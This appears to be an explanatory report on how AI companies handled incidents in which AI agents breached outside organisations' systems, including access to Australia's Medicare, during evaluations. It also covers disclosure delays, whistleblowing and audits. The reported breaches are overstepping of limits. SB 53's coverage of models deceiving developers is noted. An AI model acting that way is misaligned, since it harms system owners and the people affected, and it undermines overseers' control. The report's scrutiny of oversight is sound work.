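On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). These measures show that the company was willing to accept delays. A public announcement can't establish whether an engineer asked for the pause, an executive ordered it after the breach became public, or both.

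On 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, the non-profit AI evaluator METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Letting outsiders examine an incident is better than asking the public to trust the company. To learn how warnings were passed on, investigators would also need to interview staff and read the messages they sent before and after the breach.

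Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest evaluation took place at least three months before the disclosure, but the dates don't show whether Anthropic's staff missed the problem for most of that time or spent part of it investigating. In its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

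The third case involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Some delay is reasonable while a company checks what happened, but the owner of a system can't protect it or warn the people affected until the owner is told. A quick provisional warning, corrected later if necessary, would have been better here than a complete account that arrived later.

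SB 53 would probably not have shortened that wait. Its 15-day deadline covers incidents that cause death or injury, catastrophes that have happened, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The report goes to a California state office, not to the victim. A company that wants to do better needs its own deadline for telling the owner of an affected system, and that deadline should run from when staff first have good reason to suspect a breach.

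### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI says that open communication and constructive debate are essential to its culture. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees of AI companies do not know, understand or trust their whistleblowing policies. Neither gives figures that would let an outsider test its claim. AIWI also argues that outsiders cannot judge whether a company's internal system works unless the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI asked it to publish its policy.

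Outsiders can have trouble telling which companies the law covers, because the test depends on how much computing power a company used to train a model, which it may not disclose. In January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI as a publicly known large frontier developer, though that count is probably out of date.

California will provide a little more information from 1 January 2027, when its attorney general must start publishing an annual summary of employees' reports to that office. The summary will contain no names, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. The summary will not cover concerns that employees raise only inside their companies, which is where most people seem to start.

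Independent auditors could fill part of the gap. In September 2026 California enacted the first state law on how these auditors evaluate AI products. An auditor with access to internal records could check a sample of safety concerns against the dates of training runs and releases, without publishing anything about the models. For each concern, the auditor would record how long the first answer took, whether work continued before it came, and whether the person who raised the concern still had the same job a year later.
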